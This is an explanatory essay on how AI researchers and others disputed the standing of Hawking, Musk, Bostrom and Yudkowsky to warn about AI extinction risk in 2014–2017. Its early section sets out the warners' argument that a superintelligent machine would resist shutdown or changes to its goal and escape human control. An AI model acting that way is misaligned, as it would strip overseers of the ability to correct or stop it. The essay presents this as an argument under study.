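# How Critics Questioned the Expertise of Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky on AI Risk, 2014–2017

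## The warnings of 2014–2017 and the people who gave them

Between 2014 and 2017, four men became the best-known voices for the view that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. They were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Many of the people who made the technology disagreed with them. In the New Yorker article *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) observed that those who saw no problem tended to work in AI themselves. The dispute was over whether the danger was real and whether these four knew enough about AI to judge.

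Superintelligence, which they feared, is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An existential risk, a phrase Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Even a terrible war would not count if humanity could recover from it. A practitioner is someone who builds AI systems or publishes technical research on them, not someone who only funds AI or writes about its ethics or future.

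### The argument

The four men put their case with varying degrees of care, but it has a common core, which runs in six steps.

1. Machines could come to exceed human intelligence. Brains are physical objects, and Hawking and three fellow scientists, in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* article of May 2014, pointed out that no physical law stops particles from forming something that computes better than a brain does.

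2. Such a machine might improve itself. Designing machines is one of the things clever people do. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would surpass them at this one too, and could design a better successor, which could do the same again. The statistician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in a passage that Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, take as their starting point.

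3. It need not share human goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, took intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argued that more or less any amount of that skill could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence might have no aim beyond maximising the number of paperclips.

4. Almost any goal would give it reason to stay in operation and to keep that goal. A machine that still exists next year can do more towards its goal than one that does not, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. If someone changed its goal, it would stop working towards the present one, so it also has reason to prevent the change. Bostrom's name for the general point is instrumental convergence: some intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final one.

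5. It could then be hard to stop. Anyone who tried to switch it off or correct it would be up against something better at planning than they were.

6. If its goal left no room for people, humanity could die out. Somebody therefore has to work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds it.

The argument does not require the machine to hate anyone or to be conscious. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, quotes Hawking as saying, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." The argument also does not depend on a date. It describes a possibility, and Bostrom was explicit that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not how likely they are.

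Müller and Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would have to be intelligent in the broad way that people are, and people can reflect on their goals and give them up. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that the counting was pointless. They say the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower skill at reaching a given goal, the kind a chess program has, and it is hard to see how a chess program would ever begin to act outside its board. Bostrom's paper suggests a reply. A machine that reconsidered its goal would judge the alternatives by that same goal, so it would usually do best to keep it. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because people do sometimes revise their deepest aims, and Bostrom himself listed circumstances in which a machine might do so.

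### The warnings in order

The warnings came during a rapid advance in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data. From about 2010, large data sets and cheap video-game processors made an old technique, the neural network, suddenly effective, and researchers called the new approach deep learning. Khatchadourian reported that by 2015 Google's network mislabelled 4.8 per cent of the photographs in a common test, while people mislabelled about 5 per cent. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that a machine that could describe the content of an image was at least twenty years away. Google announced one a month later. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that had taught itself the board game Go from the rules alone. But the robots of 2015 could barely open doors, and no programmer had written code that could substantially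 improve itself. As of late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Hawking's article in The Independent appeared on 1 May 2014. The headline named only Hawking, but he wrote the article with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both physicists at MIT. They used the Hollywood film *Transcendence* to introduce the subject, then described AI's potential benefits, which they thought might include an end to war, disease and poverty. They wrote that the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could. They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the question.

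Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out on 3 July. Its central comparison, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Superintelligence* (2014), is that gorillas now depend more on people than on themselves for their survival, and people would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The book is dense and more tentative than its reputation suggests. Bostrom warned readers that many of its points were "probably wrong". It still became a bestseller, and on 2 August Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

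On 24 October Musk took questions before an audience of aerospace engineers at an MIT conference. Asked about AI, he said off the cuff that it was probably the biggest existential threat and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he added, "we are summoning the demon". Three days later, Time and Fortune both ran Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

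Hawking's most quoted sentence also came in answer to a question. A BBC interviewer asked about his new communication system, which machine-learning specialists at the British firm SwiftKey had helped build. He replied, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, 2 December 2014). He expected such a machine to redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. He also said the primitive AI of the day had been very useful.

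The tone changed in January 2015. Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, brought AI researchers, lawyers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January, and an open letter followed. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, when Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk publicised it in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Thousands of others signed later. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes all four men, the three founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much to create deep learning.

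The letter they signed was mild. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and says "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", so a signature is poor evidence that the signer feared either. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, signed it, though he dismissed the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex".

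After the letter, Musk announced a $10 million gift on 15 January for the kind of research the signatories wanted, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. That December, he and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit AI laboratory with $1 billion in pledged funding.

Musk's strongest public statement came on 15 July 2017, before the US National Governors Association. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported that Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation before harm occurred. He argued that companies could not slow down by themselves because their shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. He described a hypothetical AI system that used hacking and false news to start a war and so raise the value of defence companies. He also told the governors that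 he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be worried about it. Some AI researchers soon objected to this warning.

### What the four men knew of AI

Hawking was the furthest from AI research. He studied physics at Oxford, took his doctorate at Cambridge in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, and made his scientific reputation with work on black holes and gravity. He published no technical research on AI, though he depended on it every day as a user, since SwiftKey's software learned his habits of expression and suggested his next words. He also had links to people who studied the risks of AI. He advised the Cambridge centre, one of the four institutes that he and his co-authors had praised in The Independent, and he spoke at the launch of a £10 million research centre on the future of intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst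 thing to happen to humanity*.

Musk holds bachelor's degrees in physics and economics from the University of Pennsylvania. He had published no research on AI either, and he was not a practitioner by the definition above, though he paid some people who were. He had invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build a program that could think like a person, and he told the broadcaster CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on the field. Tesla, his car company, employed engineers who worked on self-driving software. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, describes a donation by Musk as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. His claim of access was therefore believable. It is harder to say how much he understood of what he saw, because he left no technical writing to judge by.

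Bostrom had more formal training in the subject than his critics tended to acknowledge. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a first degree from Gothenburg in philosophy, mathematics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, then a master's degree in philosophy and physics, a master's thesis in computational neuroscience and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics. He studied AI in the early 1990s, before deep learning. He published his first paper on superintelligence in 1998 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His papers on AI are about its goals, control and likely timing, and appeared mostly in journals of philosophy and futures studies. This conceptual work does not make him a practitioner, but some of his colleagues were. Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after a period at the institute, helped to create reinforcement learning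 from human feedback, a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Nearly all developers of large language models later adopted it.

Yudkowsky is the hardest of the four to classify. He left high school to teach himself and has no degree. In the 1990s he belonged, like Bostrom, to the Extropians, an online circle of enthusiasts for radical technology, and according to Ough his early excitement about AI turned to terror. He co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, one of the first organisations to work on AI risk. Newspaper readers would hardly have known his name, which does not appear in Nerlich's survey of the British press. His ideas reached the public largely through Bostrom, who quoted him in 2012 on the error of expecting alien minds to have human desires, and who wrote a chapter with him on the ethics of AI for *The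 Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky helped write mathematical papers on how idealised agents should reason, but he did not build the kind of systems that Google or DeepMind built. Whether the papers make him a practitioner depends on whether research into machines that nobody has yet built counts as technical research on AI.

### The practitioners who agreed with them

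Russell fits none of these descriptions. He and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook. He signed the Independent article in May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book appeared, and is first on the institute's list of prominent signatories to the open letter. Khatchadourian describes him as one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters within AI. The idea also began among insiders. Good had worked with Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, and Turing had said in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

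Practitioners had discussed the subject before the famous warnings. In 2008–09, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, convened a panel on the field's long-term future. Most of its members doubted an intelligence explosion would happen. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was less sure, and told Khatchadourian that claiming 99 per cent confidence in fifty years of safety "feels like hubris to me".

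Russell liked to tell his colleagues a story from physics to warn them that a field's leading experts can be wrong about what is coming, and that their predictions can be overturned overnight. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the world's leading experts on the atom, dismissed the hope of drawing power from it as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story supports Hawking and Musk less than it may seem to, because Szilard was also a physicist, whereas they were not AI researchers.

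## The objection that the warners did not work in AI

Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers, and several people who were said so in public. They were making the non-practitioner objection, which is that a warning about AI deserves little weight if the person giving it does not work in AI. Other critics said that the warning was wrong, premature, or a distraction from more pressing problems, and critics often made both kinds of argument in the same interview. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the warning coming from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. An objection to the warning itself, such as "It will take centuries," would apply equally to him, while "They don't work in AI" would not.

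### Making things that work

Rodney Brooks made the objection at least three times. He had directed MIT's main laboratory for computer science and AI, and he co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba floor cleaner, and Rethink Robotics, which made the industrial robot Baxter. On 10 November 2014, seventeen days after Musk's "demon" remark, he posted an essay on Rethink's website. The robotics site Robohub republished it the next day as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks opened by complaining of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI", without naming any of them. Motherboard presented the essay as a reply to Musk and Hawking, but "in tech" is a poor description of Hawking, a physicist, and his BBC interview came three weeks after the essay.

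That phrase is the essay's only comment on anyone's standing. Brooks mainly argued that dangerous AI was probably centuries away. Deep learning could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but it did not give a machine an understanding of what a cat is or any wants of its own. He thought the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot. It finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles over a patch of floor when it detects dirt rattling in its suction system. Yet it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it does not know that houses exist. Brooks did not expect faster computers to overcome these limits. People had flown winged machines for over a century before researchers at MIT got one to land on a branch as birds do, mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. A malevolent AI would have to understand the world, outwit people and handle tools better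 than they do, and Brooks expected each of these to be much harder than landing on a branch.

Russell would have had to answer Brooks's argument too. Its weakness is that Brooks aimed it at "intentionally evil" machines, while Bostrom's argument requires only a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal. The doubts about capability still matter, because a machine that does not understand the world cannot out-plan people.

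Brooks also cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which he credited to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. They analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions did not differ from non-experts', and the predicted date strongly tended to be 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Brooks concluded that nobody knows. If nobody knows, it is hard to see why it mattered that the worried people were "not AI", or how Brooks could be confident that human-level AI was centuries away.

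Brooks returned to the subject on Boston radio on 1 June 2016. In WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'*, he spoke of "scientists and engineers who are not in AI who have misinterpreted AI". The group now included scientists, and the station's introduction named Hawking and Musk. Brooks added that people in general misinterpret AI. We know from experience that a person who plays grandmaster chess can probably also coach a beginner or play noughts and crosses. A chess program could do neither, and did not know that it was playing a game. He thought outsiders saw a program perform well and assumed it had the wider competence that a person would have. This argument is better than the bare objection because Brooks identified a mistake that anyone can check for. It was also a fair description of the game-playing programs of 2016. It has much less force against the general-purpose systems of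 2026, which can explain a chess move, translate a letter and write software.

The most quoted version of this objection dates from July 2017. Two days after Musk addressed the governors, Brooks spoke at a robotics event held at MIT by the news site TechCrunch. TechCrunch also published an interview with him, which the blog post *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* quotes at length. The interviewer asked whether he agreed with Musk that AI was an existential threat. Brooks replied that quite a few people had said so, including Hawking and the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, and that they had in common that "they don't work in AI themselves". He said that people who do work in AI know "how hard it is to get anything to actually work through product level".

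Musk was not on that list. Brooks mentioned him a moment later, as one of those who misjudge a machine's competence from its performance, in this case that of DeepMind's Go program. Journalists soon dropped the distinction. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* applied the remark to "people such as Musk", and the Spanish-language newspaper El Cronista added Musk to the list. Brooks may have spoken more broadly on stage than in the interview, but the interview is the fuller text. eTeknix's *Scientists Want Elon Musk to Stop Saying A.I. Will Doom Us All* also changed the criterion to a background in robotics, which many AI researchers lack, and said that most of the scientists who had taken a public stand against AI were physicists without one.

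The interviewer pointed out to Brooks that Musk was worried about what AI would become, not how clever it already was. Brooks responded by asking what behaviour Musk wanted to change, since a regulation that applied to nothing yet would do nothing. This is a reasonable argument against early regulation, but it does not address whether the danger is real.

### Writing papers that matter

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, questioned Ray Kurzweil's contribution to the field. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the best-known advocate of the Singularity, a predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence and human life changes beyond recognition. He expects it in 2045. In February 2015, Lee Gomes interviewed LeCun for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and asked why the idea was so popular in Silicon Valley. The writer Nicholas Carr reprinted LeCun's answer in *Brains,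 real and metaphorical*. LeCun said that Kurzweil had "not contributed anything to the science of AI", as far as he could tell, and that no paper of his had taught other researchers how to move the field forward. LeCun also argued that rapid progress may be about to level off, because the first part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential.

The interview is poor evidence of what LeCun thought of the four men. Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with machines and was not warning anybody. LeCun was much gentler about Musk than about Kurzweil. He said that people in the position of Musk or the founders of Google have to prepare for where technology is going in the long run, so they are bound to wonder about the progress of AI. A month earlier, LeCun had signed the same open letter as Musk and Hawking.

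The interview shows that the objection had no settled criterion for what counted as working in AI. Kurzweil had got things to work at product level, so by Brooks's measure he had learned how hard the work is. LeCun granted that some of Kurzweil's products were "somewhat innovative", but by LeCun's measure he had taught the field nothing. Walter Hehl, one of Carr's readers, protested that Kurzweil had produced a machine in 1974 that read print aloud to blind people, and asked whether pattern recognition wasn't a building block of AI.

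In a June 2015 column for a Chinese computing magazine, William Yang Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, applied LeCun's kind of test by searching the research literature. The column, *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"), answered a blog post on superintelligence by Tim Urban, which had spread widely in translation on the messaging service WeChat. Wang (2015) introduced Urban as a politics graduate with a commercial blog, and himself as an insider who did AI research. He searched the paper archive of the AAAI, the main professional association for AI, and found nothing by Kurzweil and nothing on his Singularity theory. In DBLP, a German index of computing literature, he found only a few items by Kurzweil from the previous twenty years. Some were abstracts without technical content, and he dismissed the others as chatter with no data or experiments behind it.

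Wang considered the reply that Kurzweil was an inventor who did not need to write papers. He traced the history of speech recognition from Bell Labs in 1932 through IBM and Carnegie Mellon, and that of speech synthesis from Bell Labs' early voice coder. He gave Kurzweil no part in either. For lack of space, he left readers to look into the scanner, optical character recognition and the reading machine. These include the invention that Hehl had in mind, so Wang skipped some of the best evidence for Kurzweil.

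Unlike most versions of the objection, Wang's rests on a search that anyone can repeat. But the search measures only how much Kurzweil had published, and Wang seems to have seen that this was not enough, because he argued separately that the prediction was empty. He said it had no mathematical statement, no testable measure and no repeatable experiment. He noted that speech recognisers still made very many errors with children and people with strong accents, and he saw no need to worry. He also wrote that mainstream AI had never recognised the theory and that nobody did scientific research on it. That was too strong, at least for the wider idea of machines overtaking people. Eric Horvitz, whose plan for a hundred-year study of AI Wang cited with approval, had asked a panel of AI researchers to consider the intelligence explosion in 2008–09.

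### Knowing the subject

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told the Cambridge Society for the Application of Research in March 2017 that he did not think it helpful for people who are "incredible in their domains" to comment on "something they actually know very little about". He said the press picked up their comments because they were celebrities, and the general fearfulness drove away reasoned debate. The Times of London reported his remarks, and International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* repeated them. According to the report, he had rebuked Musk and Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft. He also spoke of celebrities who were scientists, possibly meaning Hawking, but he names nobody in the quotation.

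A person could meet this standard without publishing papers or selling products, by reading and listening carefully for long enough. That makes it the fairest of the criteria and the hardest to apply. Hassabis is not on record as saying what Musk or Gates had got wrong. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind and had presumably heard something of its work.

Hassabis did not dismiss the danger. He said it would come from a self-improving "seed" AI that could rewrite its own code without human oversight, which is the second step of the argument that Bostrom and the others made. In an earlier public lecture, after Hawking's BBC interview, Hassabis had said that human-level AI was many decades away but that "we should start the debate now", according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*. DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), had similarly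 written in *General Purpose Learning Machines* that everyone should be thinking very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI, and that the remaining technical problems would take a generation to solve. Legg had gone further in 2011, when he told an interviewer that human extinction would probably occur and that technology would likely play a part. So Hassabis objected much more to the people who led the public debate than to its subject.

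Musk's speech to the governors in July 2017 brought more complaints of this kind. Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, tweeted just "sigh". He told Wired that many researchers had tried without success to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI", as eTeknix's *Musk* reported. In the news site Inverse's *A.I. Scientists to Elon Musk*, Subbarao Kambhampati, the president of the AAAI, rejected the idea that running Tesla and Neuralink, a company developing brain implants, gave Musk first-hand knowledge of the danger. He thought that "Mr. Musk's megaphone" was distorting public debate, though he allowed that a small set of people might think about such things. His evidence was that the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI did not discuss superintelligence. That shows what officials thought worth discussing, but it is weak evidence about the danger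 itself.

This objection was harder to make against Musk because he employed people who built AI, but several critics held that against him too. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute told Carmichael, in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, that Musk was "irresponsible, disingenuous", since he invested heavily in AI and built self-driving cars while talking about demons. Stephan Bugaj of Hanson Robotics, which makes lifelike androids, asked whether the big shots who told people to fear robots were making robots to be afraid of. The law professor Ryan Calo pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* that a person had already died in one of Musk's self-driving cars. Brooks, too, said he would rather talk about regulating Teslas.

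All four treated Musk as responsible for working AI. A critic can do that and also say, without contradiction, that he does no research himself, but should then explain why someone responsible for AI products on public roads would learn nothing about how AI goes wrong.

### Formal training

Calo also made the plainest claim that the warners lacked standing, and one of the few that named Bostrom. In a 2017 essay on AI policy, he wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who "possess no formal training in the field". The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win* quoted the sentence on 17 August, days after Musk had tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea. Calo's explanation was that nothing in the literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal, so the predictions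 of disaster came from people without training.

Calo was wrong about Bostrom, whose first degree included artificial intelligence. "Almost exclusively" is also hard to reconcile with the warnings of Russell, Legg, Good and Turing. If a warning should be judged by whether the person giving it has formal training in AI, the same test could be applied to the reassurance offered by Calo, a law professor. But he did not rest his whole case on training. In the version published in the UC Davis Law Review, he wrote that AI posed no existential threat in anything like the foreseeable future, and that too much attention to an apocalypse could distract policymakers from harms that AI was already causing.

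A CV is more or less enough to judge someone by any of the four criteria except Hassabis's, knowledge of the subject. The other three give different results for the four men.

| Criterion | Who used it, and against whom | Hawking | Musk | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting AI to work as a product | Brooks in 2017, against Hawking and Rees | Fails | Passes in part, through Tesla's engineers | Fails | Fails |
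| Publishing papers that advance AI | LeCun and Wang in 2015, against Kurzweil | Fails | Fails | Doubtful: his papers are on goals, control and timing | Doubtful: his papers are on idealised agents |
| Formal training in AI | Calo in 2017, against Musk, Hawking and Bostrom | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Only Hawking fails all three tests outright. Russell easily passes on papers and training. Whether he passes on products depends on how much university research counts as product work, and the same doubt applies to many of the professors who criticised Musk.

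### Critics who disputed the warning itself

Many critics never mentioned anybody's credentials. Roger Schank, an emeritus professor of computer science at Northwestern University, thought worrying about thinking machines was "just plain silly". Schank (2015) took his main example in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* from Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy*. Watson had to name the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. It answered, "What is a leg?" The right answer was that Eyser was missing a leg. Watson had found the body part but lacked the concept of an oddity. Schank concluded that AI researchers could produce nothing that anyone should fear. The example shows what Watson lacked, but it does not support a conclusion about every later machine.

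At a Bloomberg conference on AI in London on 5 June 2015, Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, complained that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He also called it preposterous to spend time now on consciousness and robot rights. He is known for a harsher remark than he seems to have made. *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015) opens with a report that Google's researchers considered anyone who talked about AI destroying humanity "preposterous", but Suleyman does not say in any of the article's quotations that Hawking, Gates or Musk were unqualified.

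Suleyman was confident because he thought of AI as a tool whose capabilities people would limit, as they do with washing machines and tractors. He assumed that people could keep control, which the warners doubted. Yet his company, DeepMind, had made an ethics and safety board a condition of its sale to Google. More than a year later, Google still would not say who sat on the board.

At the TechCrunch event in 2017, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics stated the same assumption more bluntly: "We will always be in charge of our technology." François Chollet, who worked on deep learning at Google, was more careful. He tweeted that AI made a few existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created any new ones.

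The best single sample of expert opinion on Musk's speech is Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*, from July 2017. The magazine asked four AI specialists and one author to comment. It introduced them as people working on the kind of AI that Musk had warned about, so its editors plainly thought that working in the field mattered. None of the five disputed Musk's right to speak on the subject. Etzioni came nearest, with a call to separate science from science fiction. Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, took nearly the opposite view to the non-practitioner objection. She said that if people were worried about a technology, "all walks and voices of life" should have a part in developing and applying it, and she listed Tesla beside Stanford and Google as places where technologists had a duty to society.

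Two of the five answered Musk on timing. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales called Musk's remarks alarmist, because most of the researchers Walsh had surveyed expected human-level machines to take at least another fifty years. Martin Ford, a writer on automation and not an AI researcher, thought Musk's concerns "legitimate" but at least thirty to fifty years early. A long timescale makes the warning less urgent, but not false. Walsh also argued that a healthy research community was already working on safeguards and would probably have them ready in time. The warners had been asking for that research since 2014, and Musk had paid for some of it, so the work that reassured Walsh was partly a result of their concern.

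Several also said that Musk was drawing attention away from more pressing matters. For Etzioni these were jobs and weapons; for Walsh, biased algorithms, privacy and autonomous weapons; and for Raja Chatila, who chaired an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, the pursuit of economic growth at the expense of society and the environment. This argument is about how to divide limited attention, so someone could accept it and still believe that superintelligence would be dangerous. It would be stronger with evidence that concern about the distant problem reduces work on the near ones, but none of the five offered any.

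The experts on the panel disagreed about regulation, which Musk had asked the governors for. Etzioni wrote that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming." Ford feared that restrictions would let China get ahead. Walsh, the professor who called Musk alarmist, nevertheless agreed with him that governments needed to start regulating AI now, though Walsh meant the "stupid AI" already in use.

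### What researchers said about Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The record contains far fewer examples of this objection being made against Bostrom than against Hawking and Musk, and almost none against Yudkowsky. Brooks, Hassabis, LeCun and Suleyman did not name Bostrom or Yudkowsky in the remarks described above. Calo clearly attacked Bostrom's standing in his sentence on formal training, but Calo was not an AI researcher.

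Etzioni discussed Bostrom by name and with respect. In the interview in which he called Musk disingenuous, he said of Bostrom: "Nick is a philosopher, somebody who thinks on the long-term scale." He disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions, but he thought that Bostrom was building "a serious research center" and that malevolent AI was reasonable to study over a period of fifty or a hundred years. Calo had counted Bostrom's background against him, but Etzioni saw being a philosopher as part of what suited Bostrom to the question. He therefore cannot have thought that only people who build AI may comment on its future. He objected to Musk's alarm, and Bostrom partly agreed. Bostrom admired Musk for funding research, but he told the same reporter that alarm beyond a certain point was counterproductive, because it could alienate the AI researchers who would one day have to implement any safety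 methods.

The nearest anyone came to making this objection about Yudkowsky was Brooks's 2014 description of his institute as an organisation with "researchers worrying about evil AI". Brooks meant this as a mild joke, and then relied on the report that he credited to the institute. In *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a discussion on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, one reader found Brooks a little glib but agreed with most of his essay, and thought that safety research was probably premature. In its 2015 account of the institute's founding, The New Yorker described Yudkowsky only as the "primary founder" and a former Extropian.

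In public, then, critics who objected that the warners did not work in AI mostly meant Hawking and Musk. To dismiss Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the same ground, a critic would have had to explain why their years of writing on superintelligence did not count, and the AI researchers quoted here did not try to explain this.

Bostrom told The New Yorker that the subject of AI risk had traditionally belonged to "cranks", to science fiction, or perhaps to a retired physicist who could no longer do serious work and so wrote a popular book. He also thought his critics were speaking outside their competence. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of recent work on what superintelligence would mean, and that people formed opinions too quickly. Musk was ruder in July 2017, when he tweeted that Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was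 "limited", as Samuelson (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*.

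## Whether working in AI makes someone an authority on its risks

Brooks, Hassabis and Calo each made the non-practitioner objection in a sentence or two, without spelling out the reasoning. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with three other objections, including the complaint that fear of AI distracts from present harms. They wrote out each objection as premises and a conclusion, and tested it without regard to who had made it. The non-practitioner objection can be written out in the same way, as follows.

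1. Whether advanced AI could destroy humanity is a question about AI.
2. People become authorities on questions about AI by doing AI, which means building systems or publishing technical research.
3. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not do AI.
4. So their word adds little to the case for believing that AI could destroy humanity.

The conclusion follows well enough from the premises, but it concerns only how much weight the four men's opinions deserve. Some critics seemed to want the stronger conclusion that the public could stop worrying, which would require a further argument.

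### Whether the question belongs to AI

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well requires evidence or skills from two or more fields. One of his examples is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study.

The six-step argument for the danger of AI also draws on several fields. Step 1, whether matter can compute better than a brain does, is partly a question for physics. Step 2, whether a program could design a better successor, is a question for AI research. Steps 3 and 4, what goals a machine could have and what they would lead it to do, are questions for philosophy and for decision theory, the study of rational choice. Step 5, whether people could stop such a machine, depends on computer security and on how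 companies and governments behave under pressure.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) give a second reason to doubt that the question belongs to AI researchers alone. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they distinguish disputes that a laboratory can eventually settle from what they call reflexive historical science, which studies a single course of events that nobody can rerun and whose outcome depends partly on what people decide to do about it. Their example is global warming. On such questions, they want specialists in politics and society to count as technical experts alongside natural scientists. The long-term future of AI fits this description at least as well as the climate does. In 2015 nobody had built the machine in question, and its design depended on choices people had yet to make.

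A defender of the first premise could fairly reply that the argument for danger needs all of its steps, so an AI researcher could defeat it by refuting just one. If no machine could ever out-plan people, for example, it would hardly matter what philosophers thought about its goals. Ballantyne agrees that specialists may ignore other fields if evidence from their own settles the matter. He thinks this is rare, because if one field had settled a question, the others would probably not still be arguing about it. Brooks's view did not settle the matter, since he held that dangerous AI was centuries away, which would postpone the danger without removing it. The first premise is therefore half right, because knowledge of AI is necessary to answer the question but not sufficient.

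### Whether authority comes from doing AI

Collins and Evans asked who should have a say in technical decisions, and why. They began with their own experience as sociologists of science. A sociologist who enters a laboratory knowing nothing of the science may, after long conversation with the scientists, acquire interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do its work. The scientists have contributory expertise, the ability to do that work. The model case of interactional expertise is Collins himself, who spent years among physicists searching for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist of a later book by the pair, he could talk about the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

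Neither kind of expertise requires a certificate. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists advised the sheep farmers there. The farmers knew how the sheep grazed and how rainwater moved over the hills, and they had decades of experience with sheep near the nuclear plant at Sellafield. Collins and Evans argue that in some respects the farmers knew more than the scientists, who were reluctant to listen. Researchers did eventually let AIDS activists in San Francisco into the discussion, after the activists had learned the language of clinical research.

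This theory partly supports the second premise, because its test of expertise is experience, and practitioners have more experience of AI than anyone else. Collins and Evans also hold that scientists, however eminent, have no more authority in someone else's specialism than any other citizen, because they know distant fields mainly through simplified accounts. But the theory undermines Calo's demand for formal training, and under it someone could learn enough to discuss AI sensibly without building any.

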